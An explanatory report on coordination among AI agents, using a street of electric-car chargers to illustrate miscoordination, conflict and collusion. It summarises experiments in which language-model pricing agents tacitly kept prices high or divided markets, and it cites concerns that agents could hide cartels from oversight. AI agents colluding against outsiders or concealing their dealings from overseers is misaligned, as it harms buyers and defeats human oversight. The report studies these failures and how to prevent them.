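# Trustworthy multi-agent AI for socially beneficial coordination: the prospects and the open obstacles

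## What coordinating AI agents do, and what would make them trustworthy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. For example, a household that lets software decide when to charge its car is that software's principal. Coordinating agents act for different principals and decide among themselves who uses a scarce, shared resource and when. The resource may be capacity on an electricity network, space on a road or clean air along a street.

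People already share such things out by rules, prices, queues and haggling, all of which take time and money. Economists call the costs of finding the other party, agreeing terms and enforcing them transaction costs. When these exceed the gain from a deal, nobody bargains. *Scaling Trust* (2026), Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco's thesis for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses the example of a delivery van, borrowed from an essay by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. No one will draft a contract over two pence worth of exhaust fumes, so a council either closes the street to vehicles or leaves residents to breathe the fumes. If software could negotiate the deal at almost no cost, the van's agent could pay the residents' agents a small fee each time the van drove in.

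Whether the residents would be right to rely on such an arrangement depends on its trustworthiness, which is how reliably it does what the people who depend on it need. Trust is how much people actually rely on it, and can easily differ from trustworthiness. For example, a pleasant app can lead people to trust a scheduler that overloads the local network every cold evening.

Other terms come from game theory and computer security. A social dilemma arises when each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, as when farms sharing an aquifer each pump a little more in a dry summer. A commitment is a restriction on an agent's own future actions that others can rely on. For example, the owner of a large battery can make one by giving the network operator a switch that disconnects it. Verification means using evidence to check who acted, what software ran or what happened, for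 instance by reading a charger's signed meter record instead of asking its agent whether the charger waited. An oracle is a source that supplies an automated agreement with information about events in the world, such as a temperature sensor on a transformer whose reading triggers a payment.

The need for the last two is easiest to see between strangers. *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, from the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), describes a supplier's agent telling a manufacturer's agent that the supplier has a low carbon footprint. The two firms have never dealt with each other, and the records behind the claim are confidential, so the manufacturer's agent can't check it. Human auditors check such claims today, but they are too slow and expensive for software that negotiates at scale.

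### One hundred chargers behind one transformer

Suppose 100 households on a street draw their power through a single transformer. Each has an electric car, a 7 kW charger and an agent that schedules the charging. Charging at the evening peak instead of later in the night is worth £1 to the household. It also adds £3 in expected costs from transformer wear and outage risk, which the 100 households share equally, at 3p each.

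If *k* of the other 99 households charge at the peak, a household that joins them gets £1 − £0.03 × (*k* + 1). A household that waits gets −£0.03 × *k*, because it pays its share of the neighbours' damage either way. The difference is £1 − £0.03, so charging at the peak is worth 97p more than waiting, whatever the others do.

| Other households charging at the peak | Payoff from charging | Payoff from waiting | Gain from charging |
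|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0.97 | £0 | £0.97 |
| 50 | −£0.53 | −£1.50 | £0.97 |
| 99 | −£2.00 | −£2.97 | £0.97 |

An agent that considers only its own household's interest therefore charges at the peak. The other 99 agents do the same, and each household loses £2. If they had all waited, each household would have neither gained nor lost. This happens even though nobody in the street is malicious and no agent has miscalculated.

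If cooperation is only partial and 33 cars charge at the peak, their owners still come out a penny ahead, while the 67 households that waited lose 99p each. Those who keep an informal agreement pay for those who break it, which gives them a good reason to break it too.

The flat £3 is a simplification. On a real transformer, the first few cars do almost no harm, and the damage climbs steeply once the load exceeds its capacity. The figures are invented, but engineers have simulated similar streets. In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) modelled a rural German network with 99 connections and a 250 kVA transformer, which can carry roughly 250 kW. (One hundred 7 kW chargers running together draw 700 kW.) They gave 30% of the connections an electric car, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels, and had each car and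 heat pump minimise its own electricity cost against the same price. In the winter week, the load on the transformer peaked at 253% of its rating. When the cars instead started charging at random times around six in the evening, without optimisation, the peak was 78.5%. When a single program scheduled every device to limit the peak, it was 37.9%, the same as with no electric cars or heat pumps.

So software that worked well for each household, but shared no information between households, put more than three times as much load on the transformer as crude timers did. Hein and colleagues chose identical, generously sized heat pumps, which run at the same time more than a real mixture would. They also fixed the price in advance, an assumption that Hirth (2026) criticises across this line of work in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*. When cars across a country charge in the cheap hours,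 the price in those hours rises and the charging spreads out. Of the 38 simulation studies Hirth reviewed, 34 leave this out. Hirth simulated 100 households, half of them with cars that respond to the price. The street's peak load rose by 260% under fixed prices and by 5% when prices could react, in both cases after allowing for the extra electricity that cars use.

That is a large correction, but it holds only if electricity retailers foresee how the cars will respond and the cars are spread evenly over the country. In Hirth's own simulations, the peaks return where a neighbourhood's share of electric cars is well above the national average. Residents of a street where every household has one therefore cannot count on the national price to keep their transformer from overloading.

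### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

The standard classification of what can go wrong comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. The report sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether cooperation among them is desirable.

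Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a common goal. Hammond and colleagues illustrate it with language models that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the failures came from the conflicting conventions, so a far more capable model trained on the wrong convention would still pull over to the wrong side.

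On the street of chargers, miscoordination could persist even if all 100 agents aimed to protect the transformer. If each agent picks the cheapest hour after midnight, the peak moves but stays as high as before. Hein and colleagues saw a similar pile-up when they added a grid fee that fell during the night. In 99 of the 104 weeks in which the fee applied, the week's highest load came in the cheap window, and it kept at least 89.8% of its height. To keep chargers from all switching on at the same time, Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require them to operate by default with a random delay of up to 600 seconds. Ten minutes is enough to make the jump in load less sudden, but it does much less to reduce the load that follows. A car that needs 10 kWh from a 7 kW charger takes almost an hour and a half, so most sessions will still overlap.

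Conflict arises when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues count any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier as conflict, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The street where everyone charges at six is in conflict in this sense, even though no one has quarrelled, because every household would gain £2 if all of them waited. They also give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for the user if only one assistant does it, but booking a table stops working if everybody has such an assistant.

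More capable models should help with miscoordination, because most of it comes from failures to communicate or to predict what others will do. Hammond and colleagues do not expect conflict to ease in the same way, and they warn that it may get worse as capabilities improve. In the charging example, for instance, a more capable agent would be more certain to find the 97p.

Collusion is cooperation that people outside the agreement have reason not to want. Suppose the network operator starts paying households to stay off the peak, and the 100 agents agree to demand a high price. They are cooperating well, but at the expense of the operator's other customers, and their messages may look much like those of agents honestly sharing out the night hours.

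Fixing one of these failures can worsen another. Agents that communicate freely can avoid all choosing the same hour, but they can also collude to fix prices. An agent can serve its household faithfully while the system as a whole fails that household. The operator's engineers and its customers in other streets also depend on the result. A system is trustworthy if its agents spread the load when everyone means well, keep their agreements even when they could gain by breaking them, and leave outsiders no worse off than they would be without the system.

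Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that make these failures more likely, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* briefly explains. Information asymmetries arise on the street because only the household knows when it really needs the car. Commitment and trust problems occur when agents cannot make believable promises, or when they use binding promises to threaten. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops, such as agents all leaving a crowded hour together and crowding the next one. Multi-agent security covers attacks that are possible only because agents are connected. Network effects occur when a small change in the connections between agents shifts the behaviour of the whole group. Selection pressures arise when competition rewards bad conduct, and emergent agency occurs when a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.

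### Working on coordination apart from alignment

ARIA is spending nearly £50m on *Scaling Trust*, which Obadia directs. The programme's thesis sets out three requirements for agents that can act for people among other agents. Alignment means that an agent keeps following its user's preferences. Intelligence means that it is capable enough for its task. Coordination means that it can negotiate with other agents, check on them and get things done through them, even though they have competing aims, hold private information and may be hostile. Obadia and Greco note that industry is already working on alignment and intelligence. They think research on coordination can proceed separately, "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

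The street example provides a good argument for this. When 100 agents are each perfectly aligned with their own household, every household loses £2. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that agents can faithfully serve their principals and still bring about disastrous results together. Making the agents more intelligent does not help either. But a £1 fee for charging at the peak turns the gain of 97p into a loss of 3p, so even an agent that is very simple or has no regard for the neighbours will wait, provided it can compare two numbers. The fee is a cooperation mechanism, a rule of interaction that makes cooperation the better choice for each agent without changing its goals. Whoever runs the street need not inspect or retrain 100 agents from a dozen manufacturers. The Cosmos Institute essay *Of Swarms and Sand Gods* goes further and treats alignment itself as a property of the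 institutions and interactions in which models operate, as well as of the models.

AI agents can also reassure each other in ways that people can't. Obadia and Greco point out that an agent can show another agent its code, let the other simulate how it will behave, or prove that it has erased what it learned. These methods rely on cryptography and secure hardware. They say the hardware is practical now but gives weaker guarantees, while the cryptography is still too cumbersome for many uses.

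The doubt arises because "misaligned" covers two different faults. An agent may be indifferent to the neighbours, which the fee addresses, or it may fail to serve its own principal. For example, an agent might wrongly infer that its household never needs the car before nine, promise the neighbours to charge last, and keep that promise, leaving a nurse on the early shift with a half-empty battery. No fee or cryptographic proof would catch this, because the agent did what it agreed to do. A binding promise would even make the mistake harder to correct. The same difficulty arises in the first step of the thesis's own design, which turns a user's vague wishes into a precise policy. Obadia and Greco list how to avoid losing control through a misspecified goal as an open question at that step.

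Collusion is the other weakness, because whatever lets agents rely on one another's promises will help them form cartels as well as cooperate on useful tasks. Obadia and Greco concede this too, writing that teaching agents cryptography may allow some of them to "collude and cartelise against humans". A "stupid" agent, little more than a timer, can respond to a fee, but the agents that the thesis hopes for will negotiate their own terms and devise their own security protocols, which requires a lot of intelligence.

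The separation therefore holds for conduct that the rules can observe and penalise. A meter records charging at six o'clock, but the rules cannot observe what the household actually needed or an understanding that agents reach through a hidden channel. The separation is a reasonable way to divide up research, but the quality of the agents still matters when the infrastructure is good, and ARIA does not quite claim otherwise. In answers to applicants for ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), its staff explain that they mean trustworthiness largely in the sense of cryptography and computer security, that "adversarial" refers to parties with opposing interests, and that "this is not an AI safety programme".

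The work is at an early stage. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a starting cohort of seven tooling projects and two theory teams, and the Arena, the programme's live testing ground, is due to open in early 2027. ARIA rates the present technology at levels 3 to 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale and is aiming for level 7, roughly a working prototype in real conditions.

### What an assessor must see done

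Obadia and Greco break an agent's work into gathering its user's requirements, negotiating a shared policy with the other agents, designing a secure protocol to carry it out, and reporting back. These steps describe a single deal from the viewpoint of an agent taking part. Someone deciding whether 100 agents may control the load on a transformer needs to examine more than that, and in the right order, because a fee works only if there is a meter whose owner can't rewrite the readings.

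1. Set the goal. Somebody must decide whose costs count, including those of people with no agent in the negotiation, and how to tell a fair rota from a cartel.
2. Choose a mechanism, whether a fee, a rota or something else, under which waiting pays.
3. Bind the promises. An agent that agrees at noon to wait still stands to gain 97p by charging at six.
4. Verify whom each agent acts for and which program it ran, so that one household cannot pose as ten.
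5. Establish the facts. Payments and penalties depend on which car drew power and when, and the evidence comes from meters and sensors that may be faulty or in the hands of an interested party.
6. Decide how far the agents should rely on one another where proof is missing or costs more than the 97p at stake.
7. Withstand hostile, compromised and misaligned agents, including a fault or an intrusion that reaches every charger of one make on the same evening.
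8. Test the whole system together, and only then settle how much authority to give it, from advising the households to operating the switches.

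## Deciding whose benefit counts, and telling cooperation from collusion

Whether a system of agents is socially beneficial depends on whose benefit counts. On the street of chargers, that could be the 100 households, all the network operator's customers, or everyone who breathes the air near the power station that runs in the evening. An arrangement that helps the households can harm the others. In one tradition in economics, the people affected would settle much of this by paying one another.

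### Bargaining over a street's air

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Governments usually regulate or tax harmful ones. The economist Ronald Coase argued that the parties could often reach a better settlement themselves if bargaining were cheap enough, and such deals are now called Coasean bargaining. In the textbook example from CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, pollution from banana plantations harms fishermen. Both sides could be better off if the fishermen paid the plantation owners to grow fewer bananas.

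The example of the delivery van that pays residents for its fumes comes from Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In the essay, each household's agent sets its own price, so a family with an asthmatic child asks for more. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, all the agents drop their prices at once.

Suppose the fumes cost 20 households 2p each, 40p in all, and a detour would cost the van 50p. If the residents have a right to clean air, the van's agent can offer them 45p and drive in, and both sides gain. If the van has a right to the road, the residents would have to offer 50p to keep it out, more than the 40p they would save, so it drives in and pays nothing. If the fumes cost 60p instead, the van would go round in either case. The initial right decides who pays, but where the van goes depends only on which cost is larger, as long as bargaining is free and nobody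 is short of money. Krier concedes that both conditions matter, and calls the choice of starting rights a constitutional one. He would begin with the rights courts have already built up and leave changes to democratic politics.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make a more academic case for agents in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect agents to lower transaction costs and to make practical some market designs that have needed too much information from people. Their example is deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching, say, workers to jobs. Each worker applies to the job at the top of their list, each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, and those rejected apply to the next job on their lists. When the applications stop, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they have. An agent that has learned its user's tastes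 could rank a thousand jobs, which few people can do themselves.

Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question, because the reduction in effort that was supposed to fix old externalities also creates a new one. When agents make applications nearly effortless, people apply for far more jobs and employers receive more letters than they can handle.

Bargaining also fails for reasons other than its cost. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms whose automation harms other firms through the product market. A pact to automate less would help them all, but each firm would do better by staying out of it, even if negotiation cost nothing. The 100 households are in the same position, since each would still gain 97p by charging at the peak even if talking were free. Fixed negotiating rules can also prevent a deal. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*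 (2026) describes a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, point out that Coasean approaches falter when people are uncertain or disagree about how large the harm is, and nobody on a real street would know that charging a car at six o'clock costs £3.

Holdouts are an older problem. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, the last one to sign can demand a very high price. Krier proposes that the owners' agents form a club, in which each owner privately enters the least they would accept and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every owner receives the same clearing price, so he thinks overstating one's figure gains nothing and risks losing the deal. This is true for most owners, but if the price must satisfy everybody, the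 owner with the highest figure sets it and so still has a reason to exaggerate. As a further remedy, Krier proposes taxing people on the values they claim.

None of this rules out bargaining. *Coasean Bargaining to Address Environmental Externalities* treats regulation, taxes and private exchange as substitutes, to be chosen by comparing what each costs to run, including the cost of the lobbying that comes with regulation. Agents make private exchange cheaper, but that does not make it the right choice everywhere.

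### Unequal bargainers, and people who are not at the table

Suppose two households want the last evening charging slot. A care worker needs the car for a night shift but can afford to bid only 50p. A retired couple wants a full battery just in case and will happily pay £2, so the couple gets the slot. Bids measure how much people need something only when they have roughly the same amount of money. Krier makes this point himself with the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now.

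Krier's best-known reply, public vouchers for agents on the model of public defenders, does not help here, because even an excellent agent would have only the care worker's 50p to spend. Two of his other suggestions help more. One is to give everybody a basic allowance of credits to spend through their agents. If every household on the street received the same number of charging credits, and could not buy more, the care worker could save them for the nights that matter. The other is to take some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, out of the market and give each person an equal vote.

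Vouchers do address inequality between people's agents. Krier expects this gap to close without much help, as it did with phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure. Copying software costs almost nothing, which should keep agents cheap, but if an agent negotiates better with more computing power, the price of a good one could rise with the stakes. Cheap agents also may not act only for the user. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent supplied by the platform where the deal happens a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes people borrow at the alley, and warn that it may steer users towards what suits the platform. On the street, an example would be a free scheduler that comes with a charger and always picks the manufacturer's own electricity tariff. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the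 good*, expects consumers to end up with their own agents, but adds that platforms which restrict how outside agents communicate with them could keep a disproportionate share of the gains.

People with no agent are harder to provide for. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 poor residents instantly forming a coalition and naming a single price to a polluting factory. That would improve on today, when organising the residents might take years, but it would not help people whom nobody can enrol, such as the pupils of a school on the van's route or next year's tenants. A household without a car may never install a charging agent and yet pay for the new transformer through its bill. Someone has to bargain for these people or set limits that the agents cannot trade away. Krier accepts such limits for catastrophic dangers, which he says no market can price and only the state can forbid. A ceiling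 on a transformer's load applies the same idea on a smaller scale, and it protects people even if no one bargains for them.

Even a well-funded agent may bargain for the wrong thing. Shahidi and colleagues say this happens both because people cannot fully state what they want and because agents misinterpret what people do state. They expect both problems to get worse as the number of relevant considerations grows, which is why selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one. Rothschild objects that critics compare agents with a perfect mind reader, when they should compare them with the muddled person who would otherwise decide. That person often has no settled preference for the agent to get wrong. Rothschild grants, though, that a mistake does more harm when the agent completes the deal than when it only presents the options.

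By this standard, car charging is a promising place to start. A departure time, an amount of energy and a budget cover most of what a household wants, and the household will notice a wrong guess the next morning. It is much worse to have an agent judge what a family would accept in return for a little more nitrogen dioxide near its child's bedroom, because the family may not know the answer and may never learn that the agent got it wrong.

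### A test for collusion

If agents can strike deals this easily, somebody needs a way to tell beneficial deals from collusion. The messages may look alike in both cases, so the effects on people are a better guide.

1. List everyone whose costs or benefits change, whether or not they have an agent.
2. For each group, compare what it gets under the agreement with what it would get if the agents decided separately.
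3. Add up the changes for everyone, and then look separately at the people who never agreed to the deal.

Suppose the street in the earlier example has public chargers round the corner, fed by the next street's smaller transformer. Each car that charges there at the peak still gives its owner £1 of convenience but does £4 of damage, all of it to the neighbours.

| What the 100 households do | Their own street | Next street | Total |
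|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, all charge at home at the peak | −£200 | £0 | −£200 |
| Agree to wait until night | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Agree to charge round the corner at the peak | £100 | −£400 | −£300 |

Compared with no agreement, waiting is cooperation because it makes the households £200 better off and harms nobody. Charging round the corner is collusion because it makes them £300 better off but costs the neighbours £400, leaving the two streets together £100 worse off. Each household gains £1 more from the collusive plan than from waiting, so 100 loyal agents that negotiate only with one another will choose to charge round the corner.

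If the neighbours' transformer were large and each car did only 50p of damage, the households would gain £300 and the neighbours would lose £50. The total would rise, but the deal would still fail the standard that outsiders should be no worse off unless the households compensated the neighbours. They could do that and keep most of the gain.

The total cost can also stay the same, as when the agents agree on what to charge the network operator for staying off the peak. Bidding separately, each agent would agree to wait for any payment above 97p. If all 100 hold out for £1.40 and the operator pays, the load is the same as before, but the operator's other customers pay up to £43 more for it. An assessor who checked only total costs, or only the transformer, would find nothing wrong.

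Deciding whose losses count still takes judgement. A firm that hires out emergency generators would also lose business if the households kept to a sensible rota, but nobody would call the rota a cartel for that reason. The firm and the overcharged customers both lose money that someone else gains, so adding up gains and losses doesn't distinguish them. Competition law does distinguish them, because it protects buyers from sellers who coordinate their prices but doesn't protect sellers from a fall in demand. Whoever sets the goal has to make such choices in advance. They also have to estimate what would have happened without the agreement, which is difficult outside invented examples.

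### Language models that keep prices high

In the laboratory, experimenters write the rules of the market, so they can calculate what would happen without collusion. In the usual design, several language models each set the price for one seller. They choose prices at the same time, a formula divides the customers among the sellers, and each model sees the prices and its own profit before the next round. The models cannot exchange messages. Their instructions are to maximise long-run profit and do not mention collusion.

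Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the best-known version, which Garra (2026) describes and partly repeats in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. They had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices over 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Under both prompts, the agents charged more than the competitive price, the price at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone. The agents often wrote in their notes to themselves about avoiding a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, the experimenters returned to earlier points in finished runs and added it to an agent's notes, and the agent then chose a higher price.

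Economists call this tacit collusion, because the sellers keep prices high without ever agreeing to. In an example from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers who all charge the monopoly price earn 0.20 each per round. One who undercuts the others earns 0.34 once, but if they respond by competing, everyone earns 0.08 from then on. Undercutting then gains the seller 0.14 now and loses it 0.12 in every later round, so it is a mistake for any seller that values the next round at somewhat more than half of the present one.

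Lee ran this market with cheap models from four companies, in 20 runs of 200 rounds for each of 11 line-ups. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72% and a DeepSeek model 24%. GPT-5-nano captured none. Its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled, which hurt buyers without benefiting any seller, so this was a failure of coordination rather than a cartel.

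Sellers can also divide a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms produce two goods, each firm being able to make one of them more cheaply. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm withdrew from one good and neither went back, although going back would have paid in the short term. Buyers got about 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition. If each firm kept the good it makes more cheaply, the published demand curve and costs imply that buyers lost about 370 units of money per good in each round and the firms gained about 350. Specialising saved so much in costs that the combined total hardly fell, so a test based on the total alone would let this case through.

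Even small models can collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* found collusion with a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. If anything, adding random noise made the collusion worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that automatically refined prompts produced steadier collusion, which carried over to markets the agents had not seen. A company that tunes its pricing prompt for profit could therefore produce collusion without intending to.

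### What brought prices down

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tried to break up collusion between AI sellers by making them less alike. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents, told to care about future profits, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. They then varied what the agents could see, how many there were and what their prompts contained. Garra tested a warning, a penalty and a new competitor on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, scoring prices from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, reused Lin and colleagues' market. They published a list of forbidden patterns with a sanction for each, and a program monitored the public market results, applied the sanctions and kept a log that nobody could alter.

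| Change | Agents | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller cannot see the other's past prices | DeepSeek-R1 | 22% above competitive price | 7% above | Keppo and colleagues |
| One seller cannot see the other's past prices | GPT-5-mini | 57% above | 42% above | Keppo and colleagues |
| Five sellers instead of two | DeepSeek-R1 | 22% above | 3% above | Keppo and colleagues |
| Instruction to avoid collusion | GPT-5-mini | 57% above | 29% below | Keppo and colleagues |
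| Warning that the market is monitored | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Score of 0.57 | 0.24 | Garra |
| Penalty taken from profits | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Score of 0.57 | 0.08 | Garra |
| Published rules with automatic sanctions | Six pairings of models | Severe collusion in 50% of runs | 5.6% | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues |

The experiments give conflicting results on whether telling agents not to collude is enough. Given that instruction, GPT-5-mini sold almost at cost. Garra's warning removed a little over half of the overcharge, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable improvement from a written prohibition. Keppo and colleagues caution against relying on instructions because the firm that profits from high prices also writes the prompt, and an outsider can hardly check it. Penalties worked in both experiments that included them. Garra's agents were not told about the penalty and saw only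 that high prices earned less. But Garra ran each condition just seven times, and a regulator who sets such a penalty must already know roughly what the competitive price is.

More competition also helped. When Garra added a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level, the two agents' prices fell below the new competitive level. But a market with several sellers is not necessarily safe. Keppo and colleagues found that three DeepSeek-R1 agents overcharged by 36%, more than two did, and that collusion broke down only with five. Lee's four Claude agents kept most of a cartel's profits. If a dozen manufacturers supply 100 agents on the street, those agents may have only about a dozen ways of deciding what to ask for.

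Mixing different kinds of agents does not reliably prevent collusion either. Keppo and colleagues stopped stable collusion by pairing a language model with an older kind of learning program, but a large and a small language model colluded almost as well as two large ones. When Lee mixed models from different companies, groups that included Gemini became more collusive and those with Claude less so. Gemini pushed prices up, and its rivals took more of the profit by charging a few pence less. A regulator who fined only the seller that raised its price first would often miss the one that gained most.

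These results lend some support to ARIA's worry about cartels of agents that can use cryptography. The agents in the experiments had only prices to go on, and any of them could cheat at any time. The binding promises and code inspection that help agents cooperate would also let a cartel catch or prevent the cheating that usually breaks cartels up. In its thesis, ARIA also expects agents to be able to hide the nature of their dealings, including a cartel, from oversight.

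Shared information can likewise support either cooperation or collusion. Members of a price ring need to see who undercut. A rota also needs someone to see who charged when, but an independent meter operator can do this without showing each household's agent what the others charged or asked to be paid. The experiment with GPT-5-mini suggests that withholding such data weakens collusion without ending it, so the operator would still have to compare what it pays with what separate bids should cost.

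## Choosing a mechanism that makes cooperation pay

Once someone has decided whose losses count, each agent on the street still needs a reason to wait. The language models inside the agents may already lead them to give way to others, in which case no special reason would be needed.

### Whether models cooperate unprompted

Some older models cooperated less when they reasoned before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models in a public goods game, in which each of four players keeps a sum of money or puts it in a pot, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed in 20. When GPT-4o had to reason through 15 steps first, it contributed in only 33% of trials. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents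 earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 did better than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, which then declined.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues also found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) that reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation where ordinary models succeeded. But the effect varies between models. In Li and Shirado's trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 99 times without extended thinking and 93 times with it.

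Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models nearly always defect in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. The researchers suspect that reasoning no longer makes a difference because developers now train all models on reasoning traces.

But *CoopEval* instructs every model to maximise its own points, and that matters a great deal. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and had them pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe might destroy whatever they had kept. The basic prompt stressed that the group "must" reach the target and gave the players no goal of their own. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid at zero risk, when contributing only lost them money. When the prompt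 stated that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3.

A household that tells its agent to keep the bill down is giving much the same instruction, so a builder can't count on the model to cooperate by default. Huynh and colleagues also found that several models could identify the choice with the higher payoff but hardly changed their behavior. A mechanism works by changing payoffs, so it will have little effect on an agent that doesn't act on them.

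### Four ways to change the payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game for showing how mechanisms work. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Each player therefore gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does.

In a repeated game, the same players meet again and remember what happened. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. A defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 in each later round, so defecting no longer brings a net gain on average once the chance of a further round reaches one half. The players must not know which round is the last, because nobody can punish a defection in it. They also need lasting identities, since an agent that can return under a new name can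 escape punishment.

A household on the street gains 97p tonight by charging at six. If the neighbours respond by all charging at six from then on, it loses £2 every later night, so in theory even a one-in-three chance of another night is enough to deter it. But the neighbours can retaliate only by overloading their own transformer, and a single car charging at six by mistake would trigger this retaliation.

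Reputation also gives players a reason to cooperate when partners change. Each player sees a record of how a new partner treated others, so a player that defects loses cooperation from future partners. The record is hard to interpret, because a player that defected may have been punishing someone who deserved it. Under a rule known as standing, everyone starts out good and becomes bad only by defecting against a good partner. An agent can apply this rule only if it knows about its partner's earlier partners, and theirs in turn. Reputation therefore needs a shared record as well as lasting identities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure* suggests that reliable IDs for agents would let others avoid agents with a bad history or no verifiable ID.

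Mediation lets players hand their move to a mediator that has published its plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player has delegated, delegating too earns 2 points and acting alone earns at most 1. If the other player has not, delegating does no worse than defecting. The players need a mediator that will stick to its plan. On the street, the mediator would be a central scheduler that holds back all 100 cars if all 100 agents delegate, and otherwise charges every delegated car at six.

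Contracting changes the payoffs directly through payments between the players. If a defector must pay the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does. This requires something to transfer that both players value and a way to enforce the transfer, such as a deposit or a court. Everyone must also agree to the contract. Tewolde and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work in which letting each player promise payments independently did not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

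### One theorem for all four

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. Everyone charging at six is a Nash equilibrium, because a household that waited would lose 97p.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about any game in which the players choose once and simultaneously. Let *s\** be a Nash equilibrium and *a* an outcome that gives every player a strictly higher payoff. Then mediation and contracting can each sustain the payoffs of *a*. Repetition and reputation can each do so too, if the chance of another round is high enough. Sustaining these payoffs means achieving them in a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deviating at any point, even after someone else has deviated. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. In each proof, the players follow *a* and fall back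 on *s\** if anyone deviates.

The reputation theorem assumes a full record that includes partners' partners and goes back without limit. If the record is limited to the partner's own conduct, or to the last few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on empty threats.

The theorem also requires every player to be better off than when everybody charges. Suppose charging at six is worth £5 to the care worker on night shifts, who then comes out £2 ahead when everybody charges. The care worker would lose that £2 if all 100 waited, so the theorem does not cover that outcome. It covers the outcome in which only the care worker charges, which leaves the care worker £4.97 ahead and costs each neighbour 3p instead of £2.

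Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that cooperation is possible, and everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. The theorem also leaves out anyone who is not a player, so the same mechanisms could sustain the plan to charge round the corner at the next street's expense.

### How six models used the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether agents find the cooperative equilibrium in practice, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All are well behind today's best models. The models played four dilemmas in every possible line-up, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

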